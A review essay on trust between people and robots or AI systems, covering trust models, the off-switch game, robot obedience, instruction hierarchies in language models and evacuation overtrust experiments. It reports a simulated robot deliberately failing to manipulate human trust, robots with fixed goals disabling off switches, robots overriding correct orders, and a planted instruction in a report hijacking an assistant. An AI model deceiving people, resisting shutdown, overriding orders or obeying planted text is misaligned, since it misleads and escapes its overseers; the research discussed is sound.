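People don't always pick the better bet, so the model makes them more likely to pick it but not certain to. If someone thinks the robot has a 50% chance of succeeding with any object, the model predicts that she will leave a bottle to the robot about 62% of the time but the glass only about 5% of the time. If she thinks the chance is 90%, she will leave the glass to the robot about 86% of the time.

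Chen and colleagues modeled how trust rises and falls using ratings from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after each object. They then compared the planning robot with one that ignored trust. The planning robot moved the bottles first and the glass last, while the other started with the glass because it was worth the most.

In an online experiment with 201 people, those with the planning robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than other participants. In an experiment with 20 people and a real robot arm, those with the planning robot never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the planning robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

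These results show that the order of tasks matters, but they are weaker evidence that the robot needs a model of trust. A simple rule of starting with the safest objects would have produced the same order. The model with trust also predicted people's choices only slightly better than one without it. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, was −153.4 against −156.4, and it had at least three more adjustable numbers. One common way of comparing models subtracts one unit from the log-likelihood for each extra number, which would roughly cancel the gain. Because Chen and colleagues made the robot succeed every time in these experiments, stepping in was always a mistake and more trust could only help.

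### Estimating how far a machine can rely on a person

The obvious way to model artificial trust is to reverse the Beta model so that the robot counts the astronaut's successes and failures. The review by Vinanzi and colleagues found that 17 of the 40 studies of robots trusting people used the person's task performance as an input. However, these counts give the robot little basis for predicting how she will do at tasks she hasn't tried. If she has fastened twenty bolts but never spliced a cable, the robot has no score for her cable splicing.

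In 2021, Azevedo-Sa and co-authors proposed a model that describes the person and the task separately. The robot holds a belief about how capable the person is, and each task has a requirement on the same scale. The robot's trust in the person is the probability that the person's capability exceeds the requirement. The model is meant to work in both directions, so a person's trust in a robot has the same form.

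In a simplified case with a single skill, suppose the robot estimates that an astronaut's skill lies between 0.4 and 0.8, with every value equally likely. For a task that requires 0.7, only the top quarter of that range is enough, so trust is 0.25. For a task that requires 0.5, three quarters of the range is enough, so trust is 0.75. The robot can calculate both numbers before she has tried either task.

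The robot should also update its estimate of her skill from the result. In the strict version of the model, one success at the harder task proves that her skill is above 0.7, and no later failure can change that. A more realistic version allows for luck and slips. Suppose that people with enough skill succeed 90% of the time and people without it succeed 10% of the time. One success at the harder task then raises the chance that her skill exceeds 0.7 from 25% to 75%, while a failure would instead lower it to about 4%.

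In 2022, Ali, Azevedo-Sa and co-authors used the same comparison of capability with requirement to divide tasks between a person and a robot. According to Vinanzi and colleagues, Ali's group tested the method in computer simulation and compared it with other methods on the team's performance, each member's performance and the total reward. A simulation can show that the method divides work sensibly if its assumptions about people are right, but it can't show whether those assumptions are right.

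In a hypothetical example of such a division, an astronaut and a robot share tasks that each take an hour. Success at any task adds 10 points, an hour of the astronaut's time subtracts 3, and an hour of the robot's time subtracts 1.

- Splicing a cable requires 0.5. She is worth 0.75 × 10 − 3, or 4.5 points. The robot has a 40% chance of success, so it is worth 3 points, and she gets the task.
- Calibrating a sensor requires 0.7. She is worth 0.25 × 10 − 3, or −0.5 points. The robot has a 50% chance, so it is worth 4 points and does the task itself.

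The robot will now never see her calibrate a sensor, so even if her skill is really 0.8, it won't get the evidence to correct its low estimate. She would also get out of practice, and over a two-year mission her skill could fall to that estimate. A designer could have the robot give her some calibrations when mistakes would do little harm. This would lower the score by a few points now, but the robot would get better information and she could still do the job if the robot broke.

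A model with a single belief about a person's skill also leaves out fatigue. Adding fatigue would help, but it would require knowing how much each hour of lost sleep lowers the person's skill at a task such as splicing cables. Even a good estimate would give only the person's chance of success. It wouldn't settle whether a machine should obey someone it rates poorly.

### Telling helpers from tricksters

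The capability model assumes that the person is trying to help. Vinanzi and other co-authors dropped this assumption in a 2019 experiment with a humanoid robot. In their game, the robot had to find the right location of some markers with a person who might help or trick it. The robot used a Bayesian network to represent what the person knew and intended, and the researchers tested whether it could recognise the trickster. Patacchiola and Cangelosi had simulated a similar sticker-finding game in 2016 and compared the results with those of a psychology experiment.

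The game is hard because a wrong hint can come from malice or ignorance. Suppose there are two hiding places, and the robot starts with an 80% chance that the person is a well-informed helper, 15% that they are guessing and 5% that they are a trickster. Helpers point to the right place 95% of the time, guessers 50% and tricksters 5%. After two wrong hints, the chance that the person is a helper falls to about 2%, but the robot still can't tell whether they are a trickster (53%) or a guesser (44%).

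The robot needs to tell a trickster from a guesser to decide what to do next. A trickster's hints are almost as useful as a helper's, because the robot can look in the other place, but a guesser's hints are useless. If the robot treats a guesser as a trickster, it will be wrong half the time and insult someone who meant well.

Astronauts rarely try to sabotage their own mission, so a robot on a spacecraft should start with a much lower estimate of the chance that a person is malicious. If that estimate is 0.1% instead of 5%, and the difference is added to the chance that the person is a helper, then after two wrong hints there is a 2% chance that the person is a trickster and a 93% chance that they are a guesser. For such a crew, a model of fatigue and knowledge is probably more useful than a model of deceit.

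### How well researchers have tested the models

Vinanzi and colleagues classed 54 of the 101 papers in their 2026 review as deterministic, a simple approach in which the same inputs always give the same trust score, often through a weighted sum. Another 28 are probabilistic, like the Beta model and OPTIMo. Of the rest, 8 use machine learning, 2 use game theory and 9 combine methods. Researchers tested 55 of the models only in computer simulation, 30 with physical systems, 8 in online studies or similar experiments on a screen, and the other 8 in more than one setting.

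A crew can understand a simple model, but a score without a measure of uncertainty can hide how little evidence supports it. A robot that divides successes by attempts gives the same score, 0.75, to an astronaut who has succeeded at three of four dockings and to one who has succeeded at 75 of 100. Its estimate of the first astronaut should change much more readily with new evidence.

The review also found no models in which an autonomous vehicle is the truster. All seven papers on self-driving vehicles model how far people trust the vehicle, although a car that is about to hand control to a drowsy driver needs to estimate how far it can trust the driver. The review does include a 2022 model by Khattar and Eskandarian that rates drivers from a dataset of real driving, but classes it as an unspecified agent. Almost none of the models involve space. One exception, a 2023 study by Zahedi and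 co-authors, models a person's trust in a simulated Mars rover moving around a grid.

Research on modeling trust in both directions at once is at an early stage. In *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020) proposed a robot that tracks its trust in the person and the person's trust in it in real time. They argued that the person would then not need to monitor the robot constantly. Less monitoring would help a small crew, but it is safe only if both estimates are right. All ten models of mutual trust in the review are deterministic, so they are poorly suited to showing when either estimate is uncertain.

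Another problem is that around a quarter of the papers, mostly those where the robot is the truster, judge their model by the trust score it computes. Suppose a robot's trust in its partner rises from 0.6 to 0.9 over a session. If the formula adds points for every completed task, the rise shows only that they completed some tasks, not that 0.9 is a better estimate of the partner's reliability than 0.6 was.

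Vinanzi and colleagues partly defend the practice, arguing that the score drives the robot's behaviour in these studies, so it makes sense to report how it changes. This is a reasonable way to describe what happened, but it can't validate the score. Most of the other papers use outside measures such as task performance, usually by comparing the same system with and without trust. Vinanzi and colleagues count only two papers that compare their own model with other researchers' methods, though Guo and Yang's drone study, also in the review, seems to be a third.

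Researchers can test artificial trust more directly than inferred human trust. If a robot correctly estimates that a person has a 75% chance of succeeding at each of 100 tasks, she should succeed at about 75 of them. To test this, the robot would have to let her attempt all 100, including those it would otherwise do itself. Nobody can observe a person's trust directly, so researchers mostly compare estimates of it with questionnaire answers.

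### Whether a robot that models trust will manipulate it

A robot that can predict how its actions change someone's trust can also choose actions to change that trust. In a further study, for example, Chen and colleagues assumed that the robot would drop the wine glass 90% of the time, so that the person ought to step in. They also allowed the robot to fail on purpose, and reduced the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3 so that it lost little reward by doing so.

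The model's best plan was for the robot to reach for the can first, to test the person's trust. If she let it continue, the robot inferred that she trusted it too much. It then deliberately failed with the bottles, so that she would be more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. Nobody explicitly programmed this strategy. Chen and colleagues ran the plan only in simulation, not with people.

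One reply is that the robot was correcting overtrust, which calibration requires. Every robot influences trust by succeeding and failing, and one that ignores trust may leave people with a dangerous amount of it. The simulation also suggests that a robot does better when told to maximise the team's performance than when told to maximise trust. The robot pursuing performance sometimes lowered trust, but it scored −1.36 points on average, compared with −1.65 for the one pursuing trust. Designers can therefore avoid one kind of manipulation, in which a robot seeks trust for its own sake, by rewarding the robot for the team's results.

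This reply justifies the robot's aim but not its method. The person should learn that the robot is good with bottles and bad with glasses. Instead she comes to believe, falsely, that it is bad with bottles, and the robot relies on her to generalise from that to a useful conclusion. The model can't capture this difference because it represents trust as a single number, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

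The plan also assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. That might be true for a few minutes at a table, but a crew on a long mission would have months to discover the deception. Once they knew that some failures were deliberate, they could no longer learn much from any failure, and neither could engineers reading the robot's logs. The model's predictions would also fail, because it was trained on data from people who took every failure as genuine.

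Chen and colleagues point out that their arm could not speak, while human teammates would tell each other what to expect. A robot that can say "I usually drop glasses" has much less reason to drop a bottle on purpose. Designers could also remove deliberate failure from the robot's possible actions, though it would then score somewhat lower in simulation. In the experiments with people, the robot started with the bottles, which seems much easier to defend because each success was real evidence of what it could do.

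Artificial trust raises a different worry, that the robot will judge people without their knowledge. Vinanzi and colleagues recommend that people know when a robot is assessing them, consent to it, and be able to understand and contest the result. They also suggest letting users help decide which errors should count. An astronaut might reasonably ask that dropping a tool in her first week of weightlessness not lower her score for the rest of the mission. Consent is harder to secure on a spacecraft than in a laboratory, because a crew member halfway to Mars who objects to being assessed can't leave.

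## Theory and tests of when a machine should defer to a person

A machine defers when it accepts a person's decision even though its own estimate supports a different one. Whether it should defer depends on how good the person's judgement is, how likely the machine is to be wrong, and how much harm a mistake would do. The capability model of artificial trust is meant to estimate the first of these.

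### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

The robot in their game aims instead to do whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind and can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

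Suppose a robot on a spacecraft is deciding whether to flush a cooling line. It estimates a 60% chance that flushing is worth +10 points to the crew and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, because the line may be cracked. Switching off is worth 0.

- If the robot acts, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points.
- If it defers to an astronaut who always judges correctly, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points, because she allows the flush when it would help and stops it when it would do harm.

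The robot gains 4 points by deferring, although it thinks the flush is probably a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this goal never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision is useful because it carries information. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, deferring would be worth only 1 point, half as much as acting.

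### When the person can be wrong

Now suppose the astronaut makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the flush is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. Deferring is better than acting alone only when *e* is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong.

The two numbers match only because the possible benefit and harm are equal. The table shows what happens when the robot is more confident and when the harm is larger. A good action is worth +10 in every row.

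| Chance the action is good | Value if it is bad | Act alone | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −10 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 99% | −10 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99% | −500 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 34% |

A robot that is 99% sure should ignore almost anyone if a mistake would do little harm, but it should defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time if a mistake would do severe harm.

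Real people probably don't have a single error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person errs more often when less is at stake. In one version of their formula, she would make the wrong choice about 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 points either way, and about 45% of the time when it is worth 1. If the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve, its incentive to defer is then:

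incentive = (variance of its estimate) × (how strongly her decision tracks the action's value) − (size of its average estimate) × (chance that she overrules it)

The first part is what the robot gains because the person has reasons for her decision. The second is what it would expect to lose if it were overruled equally often by chance. If the robot is certain of its action's value, there is no variance and the first part is zero, so it will defer only to someone who never errs.

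*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the person signals her preferences and the robot learns from her signals. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, giving the robot a stronger incentive to defer than the evidence justified made it less valuable, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

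The game also leaves out the harm from waiting, which matters a great deal far from Earth. Suppose specialists on the ground err only 5% of the time about the cooling line, but waiting 40 minutes for their answer loses 4 points. Asking them is then worth 5.5 − 4, or 1.5 points, which is less than acting alone. Asking a tired astronaut on board who errs 25% of the time is worth 3.5 points, so the robot should ask her.

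Another limitation is that the person is the robot's only source of information about what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A camera inside the cooling line could be such a source.

### What obedience costs

The off-switch game concerns a single decision, while *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders. The person giving the orders knows what she wants but sometimes gives one that doesn't serve it. One kind of robot follows every order. Another infers what she wants from her past orders and does what would best serve that, even if it differs from her latest order.

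Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that infers what a person wants from her orders does at least as well on average as one that simply obeys them, provided it has a correct model of her and makes the best use of it. It does better unless she is perfectly rational. It gains this advantage only by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows her orders only when they are the best ones. An error-prone person has more to gain from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are a less reliable guide.

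These results depend on the robot having the right model. Suppose an astronaut gives the wrong order 20% of the time, and a robot loses 10 points whenever it carries out a wrong order or refuses a right one. An obedient robot loses 2 points per order on average. A robot that refuses half of her wrong orders and 5% of her right ones loses 1.4. If it refused 20% of her right orders, it would lose 2.6, and the crew would be better off with the obedient robot.

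A robot is likely to refuse good orders if its model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, a robot that stores rock samples might have learned that an astronaut wants them kept cold and close to the laboratory. She then tells it to use a warm, distant locker because the cold one has a contaminated seal. The robot's model does not include contamination, so it treats her order as a mistake and puts the samples in the cold locker.

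Milli and colleagues simulated this problem with robots that considered too few or too many features of each action. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than blindly obedient robots, a loss the researchers call "rebellion regret". Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones, and eventually learned to ignore the extra features. A designer who is unsure what a crew cares about should therefore include extra features rather than risk leaving out relevant ones.

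How the robot infers the person's preferences also matters. One method, maximum likelihood, picks the preferences that best explain the orders so far, without assuming anything beforehand about what people usually want. At the first order, a robot using this method is at least as obedient as any other robot that infers preferences. It also chooses the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is, whereas the method that would be best with a perfect model may not.

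Milli and colleagues used this early obedience to build a check. The robot follows its first ten orders regardless of what it infers, and for each one it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. A robot with a good model should nearly always have obeyed. If the robot often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were.

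This work simulated both the person and the robot. The person's preferences never changed, and her mistakes followed a simple formula that Milli and colleagues say does not accurately describe people. A real crew's aims would change during a mission, and ten orders given in a quiet week might not reveal gaps in the robot's model that would matter in an emergency.

### Deferring to someone the machine rates as a worse judge

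Suppose a robot estimates that it errs 5% of the time and the astronaut 20%. Under the off-switch game, those estimates may favour acting alone. The safety argument for deferring anyway is that the 5% comes from the same software whose judgement is in question. The robot with the rock samples would have rated itself highly, and it could not have discovered the missing feature from its own calculations.

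This does not quite justify deference. Suppose one robot in ten has a faulty model and really errs 60% of the time, while the other nine err 5% of the time, as they estimate. Their average error rate is 10.5%, still well below the astronaut's 20%. If every error were equally harmful, it would be better to let the robots decide.

The argument also requires that errors by a machine that doesn't defer be worse than ordinary errors, which is plausible. An astronaut's crewmates can notice and correct her mistake, but a faulty robot repeats the same mistake, and a robot that ignores orders to stop also prevents anyone from correcting it. With the numbers above, deference becomes the better policy once each of the faulty robot's errors does more than about 2.6 times the harm of an ordinary error. Errors seem very likely to be that harmful when the robot is opening a valve to space, but much less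 likely when it is choosing where to store a spare glove.

Someone who accepts this argument could still let a machine defer less over time, if the reason is evidence people can check, not the machine's self-assessment. Milli and colleagues similarly hope that robots will eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but want them to err on the side of obedience until then.

### Impaired and malicious operators

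One objection to deference is that some people are in no condition to judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. Adults can also be unfit to judge. If carbon dioxide builds up in a spacecraft cabin, the crew may be confused just when they have to tell the life-support software what to do.

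The usual reply is that a machine can stop deferring to one person without deciding for itself. It can ask her to confirm, delay irreversible steps, or consult a crewmate. If two astronauts each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. But if both are breathing the same bad air, they are likely to err together, and help from Earth may come too late.

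While everyone is well, a crew can agree on a rule for what the software may do if their judgement is later impaired. The rule might let the software start a backup air unit whenever carbon dioxide passes a set limit, provided it tells the crew and lets them turn the unit off. Some aircraft and cars already override the person in a few defined emergencies. Software that follows the crew's rule still defers to their earlier, clearer judgement, but the rule works only for emergencies they foresaw.

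Malice is a different problem because a malicious person's judgement may be excellent. In the cooling-line example, deferring to a saboteur who always chose the worse option would be worth −4 points. If honest astronauts err 10% of the time, the robot should still defer unless there is more than a one-in-three chance that the person is a saboteur. However, a real saboteur would behave well until faced with a decision that could do enormous harm.

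One reply is to separate refusing to help from resisting control. A machine can refuse to vent the cabin, whoever gives the order, and still let people switch it off. That removes its most dangerous uses without giving it a reason to resist its operators. This works well for a chatbot, which does no harm when it is off, but less well for life support, where the off-switch game's assumption that switching off is worth 0 fails. An order to stop a life-support system should probably hand control to a backup, and shutting down both systems should require two people.

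### Whose instructions a language model should follow

The robots in these models have one person to obey. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and many AI agents, receives text from several sources and has to decide which text to treat as instructions. The company that made the model sets general rules, and an operator (OpenAI's term is "developer"), which builds a product on the model, adds its own. The user then makes requests, and the model also receives outside text such as web pages, documents and the output of other software.

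AI companies handle conflicts among instructions by ranking their sources. The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, assigns each policy and instruction an authority level. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels in the December 2025 edition as root, system, developer and user.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes hard rules, which neither operators nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule prevents the model from helping a user make a bomb, but a user who asks to be "roasted" can generally override a default policy against abuse. The hard rules also partly address the objection about malicious operators, since they limit what operators can permit, even though operators rank above users.

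Outside text has the lowest priority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first edition, quotes a rule that by default the model must treat any instructions inside quoted text, attachments or tool outputs as information rather than follow them.

Suppose an astronaut asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's maintenance report, and somebody has planted a sentence in it telling the reader to mark a valve as inspected. An assistant that marks the valve misplaces its trust by giving whoever wrote that sentence the astronaut's authority. This can happen because the request and the report both reach the model as text. The assistant may have good reason to believe what the report says about the valve's maximum pressure, but that is not a reason to follow instructions in the report.

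*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines a conflict in a way that covers this case, even though nobody told the assistant not to mark valves. An instruction is active unless it conflicts with one from a higher-ranked source, and it conflicts if it breaks an explicit prohibition or goes beyond what the higher-ranked source authorised. The astronaut authorised a summary, and marking the valve goes beyond that. To get this right, a model has to find the instructions in the text, work out which are active, and follow those in its response.

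Each of these steps can fail, and more levels mean more conflicts to resolve. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, so a model must rank ten pairs correctly. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how instructions relate before carrying them out. In half of its training examples, the user's request conflicts with the operator's instructions, and the model should reject only the conflicting part and help with the rest.

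Researchers test whether models respect the ranking of instructions by measuring how much performance drops when they add a lower-ranked instruction that contradicts the higher-ranked one. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does this with 78,894 test cases in six languages. Its main finding is that how well models comply depends on the language. That could matter on an international crew, where a planted instruction might work in one crew member's language and fail in another's.

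An AI agent that passes such a test may still behave badly in actual use. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that an earlier test, IHEval, gave models ready-made tool outputs instead of having them choose and run the tools themselves. An agent that picks its own tools may come across planted text at a point its testers didn't anticipate. The tests also measure only whether a model follows the ranking, not whether the people at the top of it deserve to be there.

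### How language models judge people

A ranking assigns authority by role, but language models also judge individuals, for instance when a lender uses one to help assess loan applications. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, studied how five models judge people in 43,200 simulated experiments. They gave the models descriptions of people who differed in competence, benevolence and integrity, which are close to the grounds of trust that Mayer and colleagues identified, and in age, religion and gender. The models then made a decision in each of five scenarios, such as how much money to lend or donate.

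In most cases, the person's competence, benevolence and integrity strongly predicted how far a model trusted them, and the overall pattern resembled how people develop trust. In some cases the person's age, religion or gender also mattered, especially when money was involved. The models differed, and sometimes neither these qualities nor demographics predicted much. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* describes the models' judgements as more rigid and less nuanced than people's, with biases that may be harder to detect.

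These experiments are good at isolating bias. If two descriptions differ only in the applicant's religion and the model lends the applicants different amounts, religion must be influencing the result. The experiments are less informative about how well a model would judge a real colleague. Nothing was at stake in the models' decisions, and Lerman and Dover told them how competent and honest each person was, whereas an assistant on a spacecraft would have to work that out from months of behaviour.

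On a long mission, a machine with a small bias against an astronaut could make its low rating of her accurate by giving her too little practice, as when a robot never lets an astronaut calibrate a sensor. For example, an assistant might rate the older of two equally skilled astronauts slightly lower and so give her fewer practice dockings. Engineers could test for this bias before launch by changing only the age in a crew member's file and checking whether the assistant assigns work differently.

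### How people treat machines that cooperate

A machine that yields to people must also account for how they respond. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played games for money with either an anonymous human or an AI agent. In the Trust game, the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate. If the first player cooperates, the second can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

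The participants were online workers in the United States. They expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, but many took advantage of it when it did. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Game | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (final choice) | 43% | 22% |

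The difference was statistically significant in every game except Stag Hunt. In that game, a player who betrays a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but less than they would have by cooperating. If people had mainly wanted to beat the machine, they should have betrayed it in this game too. In the Reciprocity game, participants could exploit a partner who had just taken a risk for their sake. Those who exploited an AI felt much less guilty than those who exploited a human.

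A machine could learn the wrong lesson from how people treated the AI. The first player in the Trust game does better by cooperating only if the second player reciprocates more than 3/7 of the time (about 43%). At the 75% rate at which people reciprocated with each other, cooperating earns an average of 52.5 points. At the 34% rate at which they reciprocated with the AI, it earns about 24, less than the 30 points for stopping. An AI that maximised its own score would stop trusting these people, and its low estimate of them would be well calibrated. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from such treatment may become less cooperative.

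This behaviour varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). Second players in the Trust game cooperated with the AI 56% of the time and with humans 66% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rates were 42% with the AI and 41% with humans. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

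The 2025 paper describes exploitation of AI as absent in Japan, which is a little too strong, since a sample of this size could easily miss a modest effect. There is better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States.

All these games were between strangers who met once. An astronaut who takes advantage of a robot will have to work with it again the next day, and her crewmates may notice. But a robot that always gives way could repeatedly lose its turn at the workbench or the charging point and fall behind in its work. Ophelia Deroy, senior author of both studies, similarly says in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that self-driving cars will cause traffic jams if nobody lets them merge.

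The arguments for deference don't require a robot to be so accommodating. It can obey every order to stop and still keep its place in the queue for the charger. Making clear who else loses when the robot loses may also help. Some of the American participants in a later round of experiments knew that the AI was earning money for an institution, but they still exploited it in the Trust game. Karpus and colleagues did not test what people do when the loss falls on a particular person, such as a crewmate who has to replace the air filters by hand because the robot missed an hour of charging.

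## Laboratory experiments on how people come to rely on machines

Most mathematical models of trust assume that it rises and falls with what a machine does. Experimenters can test this by giving one group a machine that works well and another a machine that makes mistakes. If they assign people to the groups at random and keep everything else the same, any difference in trust beyond chance must come from the mistakes.

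### What raises and lowers trust

In 2011, Hancock, Billings and colleagues pooled the early research in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. They collected 29 studies, 10 of which were suitable for an analysis of correlations and 11 for an analysis of experiments. A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1. The effect in an experiment, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

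| What varied | Correlation with trust (*r*) | Effect in experiments (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| The setting | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 |

An effect size of 0.67 means that the average person in the more trusting group trusts the robot more than about 75% of the other group do. Among the robot's features, performance correlated most strongly with trust, at 0.34, compared with 0.03 for attributes such as appearance.

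The tiny effect of personal characteristics is surprising, since Guo and Yang found that some people's trust stayed low whatever their drones did. The result probably reflects a shortage of studies. When Hancock, Kessler and colleagues updated the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), they found significant influences on trust in all three categories, including the person.

The reliability of an average across many studies also depends on how well each study measured trust. De Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles and found that ten never defined trust and nine measured it with questions the researchers had written for their own study. Pooling such studies may mix trust with liking a robot or being willing to use it.

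### The evacuation experiment

If trust depends most on a robot's performance, people should stop following a robot that has just led them the wrong way. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a staged fire.

Researchers recruited volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them about an emergency. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, met each volunteer and led the way to a conference room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot went straight there. For the other half, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

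In the conference room, the volunteer closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit with red lights and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had used to come in.

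All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost minutes earlier. Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) adds that the researchers recruited 30 people but removed two from the study, and two others never left the conference room. The result therefore describes people who left the room and had to choose a route.

The groups were also small. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot, the true share who would do so could still be as low as about 79%. Because everyone followed, the experiment could not detect a small loss of trust from the earlier mistakes, which might have made people hesitant without changing where they went.

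Robinette and colleagues then gave 16 more volunteers stronger reasons to distrust the robot. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For six, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. All 26 in the main experiment had followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 in the extra tests must have done so too.

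The only way the researchers found to stop people from following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself, and even then some people still followed it.

### Why people followed the robot

Some volunteers said they followed the robot because of the sign on its side. Participants generally said they trusted the robot, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. They concentrated on it, and few noticed the exit sign. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

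The researchers also considered less alarming explanations, listed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Participants may have realised that they were in no danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The first explanation has some support, since participants rated the emergency low on realism, although they reported feeling more confused.

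Readers of the security writer Bruce Schneier raised a related objection in comments on *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016). The experimenters had told people to follow the robot, so participants may have seen it as acting for the experimenters. Students who trusted the university to keep volunteers safe would have had good reason to follow its robot. Their trust would then have been in the institution, and fairly well calibrated.

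Another reader pointed out that the robot's label named a different job from finding a conference room. Someone who has seen the robot do a side task badly may still expect it to do its main task well. Lee and See would call this functional specificity, but this explanation is not very convincing here, because both tasks required the robot to find its way around the same building. The reader proposed using two emergencies, so that people would first see the robot fail at its main task. The tests in which the robot made errors during the emergency come close to this, and people did question the robot in those tests.

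In a study by Booth and colleagues (2017), described in Wagner's slides, a robot asked students to let it through the locked door of their dormitory. The students did not know they were in an experiment, and they had recently received security warnings. When the robot had an excuse to enter, 80% opened the door. Nobody had told these students to cooperate, so they were not obeying an experimenter. They may still have trusted the people behind the robot, if they assumed that any robot on campus belonged to the university.

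### Later evacuation tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment with a large group, real smoke and a visible robot. Researchers have mostly moved to computer simulations, where they can test many more people. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019) studied two ways of guiding people out of a simulated building. In "shepherding", one robot leads a person all the way to the exit. In a "handoff", a robot stays in place and directs the person to the next robot. The researchers also varied whether the robot had made mistakes earlier and whether a crowd was running the other way. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) gives the share of participants who followed the robots.

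| Earlier mistake? | Crowd going the other way? | Shepherding | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75% | 27% |
| Yes | No | 60% | 19% |
| No | Yes | 45% | 2% |
| Yes | Yes | under 12% | 3% |

These people were far less obedient than the volunteers in the smoke. With shepherding, an earlier mistake by the robot lowered the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points without a crowd and by more than 33 with one. People seem to forgive a robot's mistake more readily when they have nobody else to copy. Astronauts will often have crewmates in view, so what the crew does may influence them as much as the machine's record.

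The simulations and the smoke experiment gave different results on whether mistakes matter, and it is hard to tell which is closer to a real fire. Someone at a computer has time to think and nothing to fear, but the people in the smoke did not find it very realistic either, and they may have been cooperating with the researchers. Wagner reports that his group's physical experiments have given "mixed results" when compared with its simulations. He also describes a 2015 physical evacuation test by Boukas and colleagues in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot's guidance.

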